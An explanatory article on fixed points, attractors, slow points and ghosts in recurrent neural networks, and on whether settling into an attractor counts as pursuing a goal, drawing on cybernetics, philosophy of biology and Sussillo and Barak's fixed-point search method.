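# Fixed-point and attractor analysis as a test for goals in neural networks

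## What are fixed points and attractors in a neural network?

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a recurrent neural network performs its task. In a recurrent network, the activity at one step is an input to the next, so the network can retain information about earlier steps. (A feedforward network passes each input through its layers once and retains nothing.) This loop makes a recurrent network a dynamical system, like a pendulum or an orbiting planet, so the same mathematics applies. An analyst looks for fixed points, the states at which the network stops changing, and then studies how the network's state changes near them. Some fixed points are attractors, which means that the network moves towards them from every nearby state.

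Much of the work on trained networks follows *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), which proposed that fixed points, and the nearly linear behaviour around them, could reveal a mechanism that training leaves hidden. The same tools may help in looking for learned goals, because a system that keeps returning to one outcome despite disturbances looks much like a system with an attractor. If this likeness held, searching for a network's attractors would also be a way to search for its goals.

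### States and trajectories

A recurrent network repeatedly applies an update rule, a function F that computes the next state from the current state and input. The state is the list of all unit activities at one moment. For a network of 1,000 units, it is a list of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 1,000 axes. As the network runs, this point traces a path called a trajectory.

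Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort requests by what the user wants done. Each word moves the network's state one step. In a network trained on equal numbers of each kind of request, trajectories for the same kind of request ended in the same outer region of the state space, well apart from the others.

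A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. A different constant input generally gives different fixed points. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) states this dependence explicitly and then analyses its networks at zero input, a common choice.

### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example has a single unit and no input:

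x(t+1) = tanh(w · x(t))

Here w is the strength of the unit's connection to itself, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A fixed point x\* has to satisfy x\* = tanh(w · x\*). Zero is always a solution. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2018) notes that no formula gives the others, so even in this toy case we have to find them numerically.

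If w = 0.5 and the unit starts at 0.8, its next values are 0.380, 0.188, 0.094 and 0.047. The state roughly halves at each step. Zero is the only fixed point, and the state approaches it from every starting value.

With w = 2, a unit that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936, 0.954 and 0.957, and settles near 0.958. A unit that starts at −0.1 goes through the same values with negative signs and settles near −0.958. Zero is still a fixed point, because a unit at exactly zero stays there, but even the slightest nudge sends it away.

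The slope of the update function at a fixed point x\* determines whether the point is stable. Each step multiplies a small displacement from x\* by that slope, which for this network is w(1 − x\*²). At zero the slope is w, so zero is stable when w = 0.5, because a displacement halves at each step, and unstable when w = 2, because it doubles. With w = 2, the slope at ±0.958 is 2 × (1 − 0.917), or about 0.17, so a displacement of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0017 after one step. Both of these points are therefore stable and are attractors.

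Heim and Avery (2019), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series*, trace what happens as w rises from one case to the other. At w = 1 zero loses its stability and two new stable points branch off from it, above and below. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of fixed points a bifurcation. Exactly at w = 1 the slope is 1, and the slope alone cannot settle whether zero attracts. (It does, but very slowly: a unit that starts at 1 is still at about 0.12 after a hundred steps.)

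An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to it. With w = 2, every positive starting state converges to +0.958 and every negative one to −0.958, so the unstable fixed point at zero separates the two basins. This lets the unit store one bit. If an input pushes it to the positive side and is then removed, the unit will hold a value near 0.958 for as long as it runs. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) builds a memory cell on the same division and proves that the cell's two basins are the two sides of its unstable point.

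A constant input b, which changes the rule to tanh(w · x + b), shifts the fixed points. With w = 2 and b = 0.3, the stable points are at about 0.978 and −0.908, and the unstable one is at about −0.311. A unit that starts at −0.2 is nearer to the lower attractor but ends at the upper one, because it starts above the unstable point. Heim and Avery say the state goes to the closest attractor, which is true only in the symmetric case without input.

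Ceni and colleagues show that this network can have one, two or three fixed points, and they derive where the number changes. For w = 2, their formula gives a threshold input of about 0.533. At the threshold the lower stable point and the unstable point merge, and above it only the upper attractor remains. With b = 0.6, a unit that starts at −0.958 rises slowly, crosses zero on the twelfth step and then moves quickly to the upper attractor. At −0.7 it moves only about 0.034 in a step, although there is no longer a fixed point nearby. A state like this, where very little changes per step, is called a slow point.

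Neuroscientists also look for basins in living brains. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which rats learned a square and a circular enclosure. In four of six animals, the cells that mark location fired in quite different patterns in the two enclosures. The experimenters then put the animals in octagonal enclosures of intermediate shape. The cells mostly switched abruptly from one learned pattern to the other, as they would when crossing the boundary between two basins. A similar experiment by another group found more gradual change, so the result does not hold under all conditions. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) gives the signs of an attractor in a real system: its states gather in a small part of the state space, return there after a disturbance, and stay there without an outside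 signal.

### Many units: the Jacobian and its eigenvalues

A network with many units needs more than one slope, because a change in any unit can alter every other. The Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes. In a network that runs in steps, its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's current value. Linearization replaces the network near a fixed point with the linear system this matrix defines, in which the next displacement from the fixed point is the Jacobian times the current displacement.

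A matrix of this kind usually has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue, λ. A displacement along an eigenvector is multiplied by λ at every step, or by λ to the power k after k steps, so each eigenvalue plays the same role as the slope did for one unit. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in pairs, and then the state turns around the fixed point as it approaches or leaves. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020), a tutorial for beginners, explains this case.

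*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that, in a network that runs in steps, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has magnitude |λ| below 1 and unstable if any has magnitude above 1. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the network is at the threshold, like the single unit at w = 1. Ceni and colleagues add that as long as no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, the linear system faithfully describes how the real network behaves close to the fixed point. The description may not hold farther away.

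Eigenvalues also measure memory. The time constant of a direction is

τ = −1 / ln|λ|

for |λ| below 1, and it is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size. For λ = 0.5 that is about 1.4 steps; for λ = 0.99 it is about 100. A small change in an eigenvalue near 1 therefore makes a large difference to how long a network can hold on to something. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* uses this quantity to estimate how long a network remembers a given word. In a network trained to classify the sentiment of text, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports a slowest direction with a time constant of hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes an eigenvalue of 0.99 or more.

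Many networks, especially those that model the brain, run in continuous time. Their rule gives the rate of change of the state, and a fixed point is a state where that rate is zero. The Jacobian describes how a small displacement alters the rate, and a displacement shrinks when the real part of the corresponding eigenvalue is negative. Discrete and continuous time are both widely used, and the same eigenvalue can have opposite meanings in them. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.5 means that a displacement shrinks in discrete time but grows in continuous time.

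| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed point | every \|λ\| below 1 | every real part below 0 |
| Saddle | some \|λ\| above 1, some below | some real parts above 0, some below |
| Slow direction | λ close to 1 | λ close to 0 |
| Time constant of a shrinking direction | −1 / ln\|λ\| | −1 / (real part of λ) |

*Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) sets out one network in both continuous and discrete time and observes that the two forms have the same fixed points but different stability conditions. For the single unit in continuous time, the rule is dx/dt = −x + tanh(w · x), and with w = −2 the eigenvalue at zero is −3, so zero is stable. In discrete time the eigenvalue is −2, so zero is unstable, and the unit overshoots it at each step and ends up alternating between +0.958 and −0.958. Ceni and colleagues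 describe an intermediate case in which units move only a fraction α of the way to their new value at each step. Changing α doesn't move the fixed points but can change their stability. For the unit with w = −2, the alternation stops once α is below two thirds.

### Saddles, lines and loops

Pollock notes that a purely linear network has either one isolated fixed point or a continuum of them. Nonlinear networks can have many fixed points of different kinds, and much of the analysis is working out how they relate to each other.

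A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. The everyday picture is a mountain pass: a ball rolling down from the heights on either side comes to the pass and then drops into one valley or the other. Sussillo and Barak illustrate it with a system of two variables in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) · x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The network has attractors at (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2) and a saddle at (0, 0). The Jacobian at the saddle has eigenvalues of about −1.37 and +0.37, so the state approaches the saddle along one direction and moves away more slowly along another. At each attractor, both eigenvalues are −1. In a large network, a saddle with one unstable direction and hundreds of stable ones can draw in states from a wide region and then send them to two different attractors. This makes it a natural decision point, and Sussillo and Barak found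 such saddles between the memory states of a network they had trained.

The picture of a landscape with hills and valleys is literally correct only for some networks. Khona and Fiete point out that when the connection from unit i to unit j always equals the one from j to i, and the units follow standard rate dynamics, the network has an energy function that its state always descends, like a ball rolling downhill. Trained networks rarely have that symmetry, so their states can keep circling, which is impossible for a state that always moves downhill.

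A line attractor is a continuous line of stable or nearly stable states. It works like a level gutter, where a marble rolls to the bottom from either side and rests wherever along the gutter it arrived. The state's position along the line can hold a graded value, such as an amount or an angle, whereas the one-unit network could hold only a plus or a minus. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two units that inhibit each other with strength 1 and each receive a constant drive of 1. While both are active, both change at the same rate, 1 − x₁ − x₂, so their total moves to 1 and the difference between them stays the same. If the state starts at (0.5, 0.7), where the total is 1.2, both units fall equally until the state stops at (0.4, 0.6). The eigenvalues are −2 across the line and 0 along it.

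That eigenvalue is zero only when the inhibition is exactly 1. Weakening the inhibition to 0.99 makes the eigenvalue −0.01, which leaves a single fixed point in the middle, and the stored difference slowly fades towards it. Strengthening it to 1.01 makes the eigenvalue +0.01, so the middle becomes a saddle and the state drifts to one end of the line or the other. In both cases the state still reaches the neighbourhood of the old line in about half a unit of time, then takes on the order of a hundred units to move along it. The line of fixed points has been replaced by a slow manifold, a curve or surface that trajectories reach quickly and then follow slowly. Ságodi and colleagues use an established theorem to show that any bounded line, ring or surface of fixed points that attracts strongly enough from all sides leaves behind a slow manifold of the same shape after any sufficiently small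 change to the network.

An attractor doesn't have to be a fixed point. A limit cycle, for example, is a closed loop of states that nearby trajectories converge to and then repeat, as a pendulum clock returns to its usual swing after someone bumps it. The discrete unit with w = −2 has the simplest similar attractor, a loop of two states. Its only fixed point is the unstable one at zero, so an analyst who listed only fixed points would miss the one pattern the network settles into.

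## When does settling into a state count as pursuing a goal?

Scientists and philosophers were debating the likeness between goals and stable states long before anyone trained a recurrent network. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defended the idea of purpose, which had lost credibility because it seemed to need a cause that comes after its effect. They proposed that a machine or animal behaves purposefully when the gap between its present condition and some final condition controls what it does next. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its hands move towards no particular final position, even though its designer had a purpose.

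In discrete time, the simplest version of such feedback is

x(t+1) = x(t) + k · (g − x(t))

where x is the quantity under control, g is the goal and k is the strength of the correction. Each step multiplies the error, x − g, by 1 − k. With k = 0.5 the error halves every time, and g is an attractor. With k = 2.2 each correction overshoots, so an error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe this kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient is certainly trying to drink. Even on the cybernetic account, then, a system can have a goal without having an attractor there.

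Rosenblueth and colleagues also hold that behaviour can be purposeful only if it is active, which requires the object itself to supply the energy for it. A ball rolling downhill fails this condition because its energy comes from whatever lifted it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, similarly distinguishes a stable system, which returns to equilibrium without effort, from a goal-directed one, which has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A heated room in winter, for example, would drift towards the outdoor temperature if the thermostat did nothing. Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) builds this distinction into its definition of a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor.

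The energy condition makes sense for rooms and organisms, but it is hard to apply to a neural network running on a computer. The units have no energy supply of their own, and the processor does much the same arithmetic whether the state is falling back to rest or holding a value against a disturbance.

### The marble in the bowl

Later philosophers looked for signs of a goal that an observer could check without knowing the mechanism. Ernest Nagel chose two, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts to disturbances that could divert it from the goal. Bedau illustrates both in *Goal-directed systems and the good* with the water content of mammals' blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and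 the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level returns to normal.

A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any side, and it comes back if someone pushes it. Hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal, and Nagel didn't either, so he added a requirement that the variables governing the system be independent of each other. Bedau goes through the possible readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to almost every one:

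- Perhaps the system needs two independent variables of any kind. A pendulum on a rubber band has them, because gravity pulls the bob while the local temperature changes the length of the band.
- Perhaps it needs two independent restoring forces. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has those.
- Perhaps the two restoring forces must also work in coordination. That excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it excludes the kidneys and muscles too, since each responds only to the blood.
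- Perhaps the link between disturbance and correction must depend on how the system is built, as it does in a steam engine with a governor that regulates its speed. The marble's does: shatter the bowl and the marble no longer returns.

Complexity also doesn't make settling into a state count as pursuing a goal. Bedau's example is a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with a band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

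Bedau argues that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits no one and nothing. If the same marble and bowl served as an organ of balance inside an animal, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though the marble would move exactly as before. If Bedau is right, studying a system's internal dynamics cannot settle whether it has a goal.

However, if a goal has to involve benefit, a network that steered events towards an outcome that benefited nobody would have no goal, and investigators would particularly want to catch such a network. The marble organ's new status may also come from something other than benefit. Once the marble is inside the animal, its position affects what the animal does, and we can describe that connection without deciding what is good for the animal.

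### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) takes the opposite approach and counts the marble as an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move from a broad basin of attraction towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition applies to a whole physical system. A building crew, their materials and the site together form an optimizing system, because the house still gets built if someone removes a few walls overnight. Billiard balls on a table do not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

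One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest at the right answer. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the later steps correct it and the output is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

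The program's update rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.004 · x(t) · (x(t)² − 2)

so the analysis of the one-unit network carries over to it. The slope at the square root of two is 0.984, which makes it a stable fixed point with a time constant of about 62 steps. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. A guess of exactly 0 stops the program at 0, which is an unstable fixed point. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and so does a guess of 20, which jumps to −11.84 on the first step. A guess of 30 overshoots further each time and never settles.

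Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how strong they can be, without changing where it ends up. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position and speed, but not from someone reshaping it into a cube or putting a barrier in its way. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the combined system is more robust. It is also more fragile in one respect, because a single flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot.

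Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part of a system that does the optimizing from the part it works on. The robot and the ball separate cleanly, but a tree can't be divided this way. It grows towards its full size from many starting points, and will sprout a new trunk if someone cuts down the old one, but no part of it is an optimizer acting on the rest. Flint considers whether DNA might be that optimizer and rejects the idea, because DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of water and nutrients.

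A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target that it reaches just as well. Flipping a sign in the robot's code could make it push the ball to the highest point of the valley. No comparably small change will make a ball rolling on its own end up somewhere else. The tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

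This last measure comes closest to what people usually mean by having a goal, because it implies that some small part of the system determines the outcome. But it doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. If you change the 2 in the square-root program's formula to a 3, the program converges to 1.732 just as reliably.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) formally defines what makes a decision procedure retargetable. The procedure takes parameters, such as the value of each outcome, and picks an outcome from set A or set B with some probability. It is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation of the parameters turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In the paper's example from the video game Pac-Man, a player who values death by ghost at 10 and two kinds of fruit at 5 and 0 heads for the ghost. Swapping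 the 10 and the 5 sends the player to a fruit instead.

Their definition also admits procedures that have no target. A player who ignores θ and picks one of the three outcomes at random is always more likely to get one of the two fruits than the one ghost, so no setting ever needs reversing and the condition holds trivially. Flint's informal version is stricter here because it requires the system to reach its new target reliably.

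### Too many attractors

An obvious objection is that Flint has redescribed attractors, and Flint calls the concept very close to that of a dynamical system with one or more attractors. In the comments on the essay, Richard Ngo asked about a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle, an example he credits to Ramana Kumar. Matter falls into the black hole from many starting arrangements and despite many disturbances. Flint agreed that this is an optimizing system, much like a ball rolling down a hill, and conceded that the definition is therefore not yet a good account of agency. Another commenter gave the example of a metal bar whose temperature evens out along its length.

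*Defining optimization*, a web page on open problems in the theory of agents, also classes attractors as optimizers and treats agents as a more interesting kind of optimizer. This position is consistent, but it makes the definition useless for detecting goals. If every attractor counts, finding one in a network shows only that the network is an optimizing system in the same sense as a marble in a bowl.

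Ngo proposed defining optimization by the computation a system carries out, such as whether it plans towards a goal using abstractions, rather than by outcomes. Another commenter, johnswentworth, objected that the outcome-based definition leaves out some systems that optimize. For example, a program could find the lowest point of a function by solving an equation directly, without a sequence of improving guesses. Such a program surely optimizes, even though nothing converges. Flint replied that these methods are rare in practice because they tend to be numerically unstable. That may be true of numerical software, but a feedforward network could, in principle, choose a good action in a single pass, and a search for attractors would find nothing in it.

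Another criticism, which one reader passed on from a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, is that the definition doesn't specify how small the target set has to be. Some of Flint's own classifications depend on its size. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the water starts and ends in the same set of configurations. The universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimizer, because it tends towards disordered configurations, and almost all possible configurations are disordered. In reply to Ngo, Flint suggested comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin, which would give a rock in an empty box a score of zero.

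Another commenter objected that this ratio depends on how one describes the system. Adding dummy variables that always go to zero makes the basin larger but leaves the target the same size.

The problem is serious for neural networks. Suppose every unit's activity lies between −1 and 1, and a state counts as on target when each unit is within 0.1 of its final value. With one unit, the target takes up a tenth of the space. With ten units, it takes up one ten-billionth, even if the nine added units only decay to zero. With no tolerance, the target is a single point with no volume, so every stable fixed point gets the best possible score. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system, but suspected that the result would still depend on the observer.

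### An endpoint, a target and a plan

People who say that a system has a goal may be making any of three claims, and stronger claims need more evidence. The weakest is that the system's state reliably ends up in a certain place. A stronger claim is that a variable inside the system specifies that place, so changing the variable changes where the system ends up. The strongest is that the system uses a model of its surroundings to choose how to get there.

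A marble in a bowl satisfies only the weakest claim. A thermostat also has a target variable, the setting on its dial. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives a good reason to want something like the dial, which is that behaviour alone doesn't determine what the goal is. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up. Its goal cannot be the place where it ends up, because it will never reach the stream.

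Okasha thinks the most promising account of pursuing a goal is that the system has an inner state representing the goal, compares it with the actual state and changes the actual state accordingly. This needn't involve consciousness. The account may not cover every process that biologists call goal-directed, such as a tadpole's development into a frog. Okasha allows that if these processes share no inner mechanism, people may be projecting the goals onto nature.

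It also matters which variable the inner state stands for. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, but the benefit of moving is probably something else, such as safety from predators. The two vary together in nature, so a biologist has to change the light artificially to find out which one the plankton track.

Evidence for a model is harder to get. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast an amoeba, which follows whatever it is reacting to, with a cat that runs to where the mouse will be. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work Okasha reviews, counts an animal as acting towards a goal only if it stops working for a reward it no longer values and can learn that a different action now produces the reward. By the first criterion, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food the experimenter has made unappealing is acting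 out of habit. Okasha accepts that some kind of learning matters but finds the second criterion too strict, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn about cause and effect in this way.

Behaviour can also look planned when it isn't. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach prey they can no longer see, and appear to survey the route beforehand. Experiments showed that they were following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

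In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, the philosophers Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as transient attractors, but for them settling into one is not enough for genuine goal-directedness. The system must also start an action in relation to the goal, compensate for disturbances along the way, and end the action appropriately, either by recognizing success or by giving up in a coherent way. A network that stays at a fixed point for as long as it runs might meet the second requirement, but it would not meet the third.

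A workable definition for neural networks falls between the thermostat's dial and the cat's prediction. Goal-directed computation is processing that uses a target variable to bring about an outcome, so that changing the variable changes the outcome. It doesn't require a model, but the analyst has to know which quantity is the outcome, and the next example shows why the dynamics alone aren't enough to determine that.

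### A stored target that looks like a memory

Take a system in continuous time with one variable:

System A: x′ = −k(x − c)

Here x′ is the rate of change of x, k is a positive constant, and c is a number that the network's weights determine. The state approaches c from any starting point. If k = 2, c = 3 and x starts at 0, then x reaches 2.59 after one unit of time and 2.95 after two. The endpoint changes only if the weights change.

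Now let the system store its endpoint as part of its state:

System B: x′ = −k(x − g), g′ = 0

If g is 3, x follows the same path as before, so an experimenter who measures and pushes only x cannot tell the two systems apart. But if the experimenter changes g to 5, x moves to 5 and returns there after any further push. System B is therefore retargetable, and g is its target variable.

In the space with axes x and g, the Jacobian of system B is

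| | Effect of x | Effect of g |
|---|---|---|
| **on x′** | −k | k |
| **on g′** | 0 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are −k and 0. The eigenvector for −k points along the x-axis, and the eigenvector for 0 points along the line x = g because it changes x and g by the same amount. That line of fixed points is a line attractor, and an analyst who found it in a trained network would have found a stored target.

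Because system B has a zero eigenvalue, nothing undoes a push to g, which makes the system easy to retarget but also leaves it unprotected. Whether B counts as robust in Flint's sense depends on the target set. The system always returns to the line x = g, but it has no tendency to return to the point (3, 3). If the eigenvalue were slightly below 0, the target would slowly fade, like the stored difference in the two-unit example of Ságodi and colleagues.

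The same equations also describe a memory. Suppose a network sees a brief stimulus and stores its strength as m, while another internal variable y gradually comes to match what is stored:

Memory filter: y′ = −k(y − m), m′ = 0

This is system B with different letters, so it has the same Jacobian, eigenvalues and line of fixed points. It also passes the same intervention test, since changing m from 3 to 5 moves y to 5. Yet y may be only a smoothed copy of the memory, with no effect on anything outside the network. Because the equations are identical, we can't tell from the eigenvalues, or from any other property of the equations, whether the stored number is a goal or a memory.

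The cases differ in what x is and what it acts on. If x is the temperature of a room and g is the setting of a thermostat, then the term −k(x − g) describes heating and cooling. The controller compares the two temperatures, and the room responds. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, the room drifts away from the setting even though g hasn't changed. The equation for x covers both the controller and the room, which is why agents need an analysis that includes their environment. In the memory filter, the equation describes only events inside the network.

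The thermostat also shows that a fixed point and a target can differ. A steady draught adds a constant d to the equation, and the room then settles at g + d/k. With k = 2 and d = −4, a room with the dial at 20 degrees settles at 18, so an analyst who took the fixed point to be the goal would be wrong by two degrees.

Sometimes one variable is both a memory and a target. Suppose a network controlling an arm has to remember where a light flashed and later reach to that spot. The stored location records the stimulus and also specifies where the arm should go. If the task is instead to reach to the opposite side, the light and the target are in different places. The network could hold the light's location until it is time to move, or it could work out the opposite location immediately and hold that. The analyst might find a line attractor with the same eigenvalues in either case. To find out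 which location the network is holding, the analyst would have to compare positions along the line between trials with reaches towards the light and trials with reaches away from it, and then move the state along the line to see where the arm goes.

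## How are fixed points and slow points found in a trained network?

Before pushing a state along a line attractor or from one basin into another, an analyst has to find these structures in the trained network. Stable fixed points are easy to find, because the state usually settles into one if the input stays constant. Running the network backwards in time finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because almost every trajectory that comes near one leaves again, whether time runs forwards or backwards. Sussillo and Barak solved this problem by searching directly for points where the network's state hardly changes.

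### Minimizing the speed

Their search minimizes the function

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

Here F(x) is the rate of change of the state or, for a network that runs in steps, the next state minus the current one. Its length, |F(x)|, is the speed of the state, so q has the same form as the kinetic energy of an object with mass 1. The function q is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. The search starts from some state and keeps adjusting it to make q smaller.

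Moving downhill on q can take the state in the opposite direction from the network's own dynamics. In the one-unit network with w = 2, the dynamics take a state of 0.1 up to the attractor at 0.958, but moving downhill on q takes it down to the unstable fixed point at 0. The same happens from any positive starting state below about 0.44.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and pick a random sample of the states it passes through.
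2. Choose an input and hold it constant.
3. From each sampled state, minimize q until the optimizer can get no lower, or until q falls below a chosen cutoff.
4. Throw out the failures and merge results that are almost identical.
5. Compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each remaining point.
6. Sort the points by their number of unstable directions. Attractors have none. To see which attractors a saddle leads to, start the network slightly to either side of it along the unstable direction.

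### Where a linear description works

The last two steps rely on linearization. Near a candidate point x\*, the rate of change at a displacement δ is

F(x\* + δ) = F(x\*) + F′(x\*) δ + ½ δ F″(x\*) δ + …

F(x\*) is a constant drift, F′(x\*) is the Jacobian, and the term with F″ describes how the dynamics curve away from the linear picture. Sussillo and Barak ask for the linear term to be larger than both of its neighbours:

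|F′(x\*) δ| > |F(x\*)|

|F′(x\*) δ| > |½ δ F″(x\*) δ|

The first inequality sets a minimum size for the displacement, and the second sets a maximum. With a single variable, a drift of 0.001, a slope of 0.5 and a second derivative of 1, the linear description works for displacements between 0.002 and 1. If the drift were above 0.5 with the same slope and second derivative, no displacement would satisfy both conditions. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so there is no lower limit.

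A slow point can therefore be nearly as useful as a fixed point, so the search also keeps states where q is small but not zero. But q measures only the drift, so a state can have a tiny q and such strong curvature that the linear description fails almost immediately. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that a more elaborate function than q might do better.

### Ghosts

The search can also get stuck at a minimum of q that is not a fixed point. The gradient of q, which is the transposed Jacobian times F, is zero at any minimum. At a fixed point, it is zero because F is zero. It is also zero if the whole Jacobian is zero, which is rare in a large network, or if the transposed Jacobian maps F, the direction in which the state is moving, to zero. Sussillo and Barak expect this last case to be the most common kind of minimum that is not a fixed point in recurrent networks.

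They illustrate it with two variables:

x₁′ = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a)

x₂′ = x₁ − x₂

Any fixed point must have x₁ = x₂. With a = −0.3 there are two fixed points, a stable one at about 1.05 in both variables and a saddle at about −0.05. They move toward each other as a rises, merge at (0.5, 0.5) when a = 0, and disappear when a is positive. With a = 0.3 there is no fixed point, but q still has a minimum of 0.0225 at (0.5, 0.65). Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost.

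The Jacobian at the ghost is

| | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **on x₁′** | −1 | 1 |
| **on x₂′** | 1 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. (Sussillo and Barak mistakenly print the second as −√2.) Trajectories from a wide area converge quickly along the direction with eigenvalue −2, then drift along the other, with both variables falling by 0.15 per unit of time. For small positive a, the state takes roughly 2π/√a units of time to pass the ghost, or about 36 at a = 0.03 and 115 at a = 0.003.

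Every ghost has a zero eigenvalue, because the transposed Jacobian can cancel a nonzero F only if the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue. In the previous section, a zero eigenvalue was a sign of a stored target or memory, because nothing undid a push in that direction, but at a ghost it indicates only a slow stretch of a path. An analyst who finds a zero eigenvalue needs to check for a whole line of slow points before concluding that the network stores anything there. Even then, whether the line is a real line attractor can be disputed.

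### Three trained networks

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three networks that they had trained without specifying a mechanism. One was a 3-bit flip-flop, a memory device with 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1, and each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input while ignoring the other two inputs. The three outputs have eight possible combinations of signs, so the network needs eight memories.

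"Opening the Black Box" (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) drove a trained network through every transition between its eight three-bit memories, picked 600 of the states it passed through, and minimized q, a measure of how fast the state changes, starting from each one with the inputs at zero. This gave 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two have four unstable directions each and no obvious use. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, so there are more one-direction saddles than such pairs. Some pairs have more than one saddle between them, unlike in networks designed by hand to store eight patterns.

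To check that the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak raised the strength of the input pulse for the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory came closer to a saddle and eventually crossed to the new memory. This is better evidence than a map of fixed points alone, because it shows that the saddle affects the network's trajectory during the task. However, as with the memory filter in the previous section, the experimenters could call the attractors memories rather than targets only because they had set the task.

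The second network, with 200 units, produces a sine wave. A constant input sets the frequency to one of 51 values from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per second. The network's normal activity runs round a closed loop far from any fixed point, but when Sussillo and Barak held the input at the value for each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of every loop. (The four slowest waves had a second one outside the loop, which they set aside.) Each central point has two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The two unstable eigenvalues are a complex pair, so the state spirals outwards, and their imaginary part closely matches the frequency the network has to produce. The match is so good because the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along all 51 loops.

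The third network, with 100 units, receives pulses of any strength between −1 and 1, from 5 to 30 seconds apart, and outputs the average of the last two. It has to hold two graded values at once. An ideal solution would be a flat sheet of fixed points, with one direction for each value. Sussillo and Barak instead found a sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero and 98 directions along which activity decays quickly. Two points on the sheet had q around 10⁻²¹, and Sussillo and Barak treated these as fixed points but allowed that they might be ghosts. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet, the state drifted in an orderly pattern governed by these two points. The drift hardly matters in a normal run of about 30 seconds.

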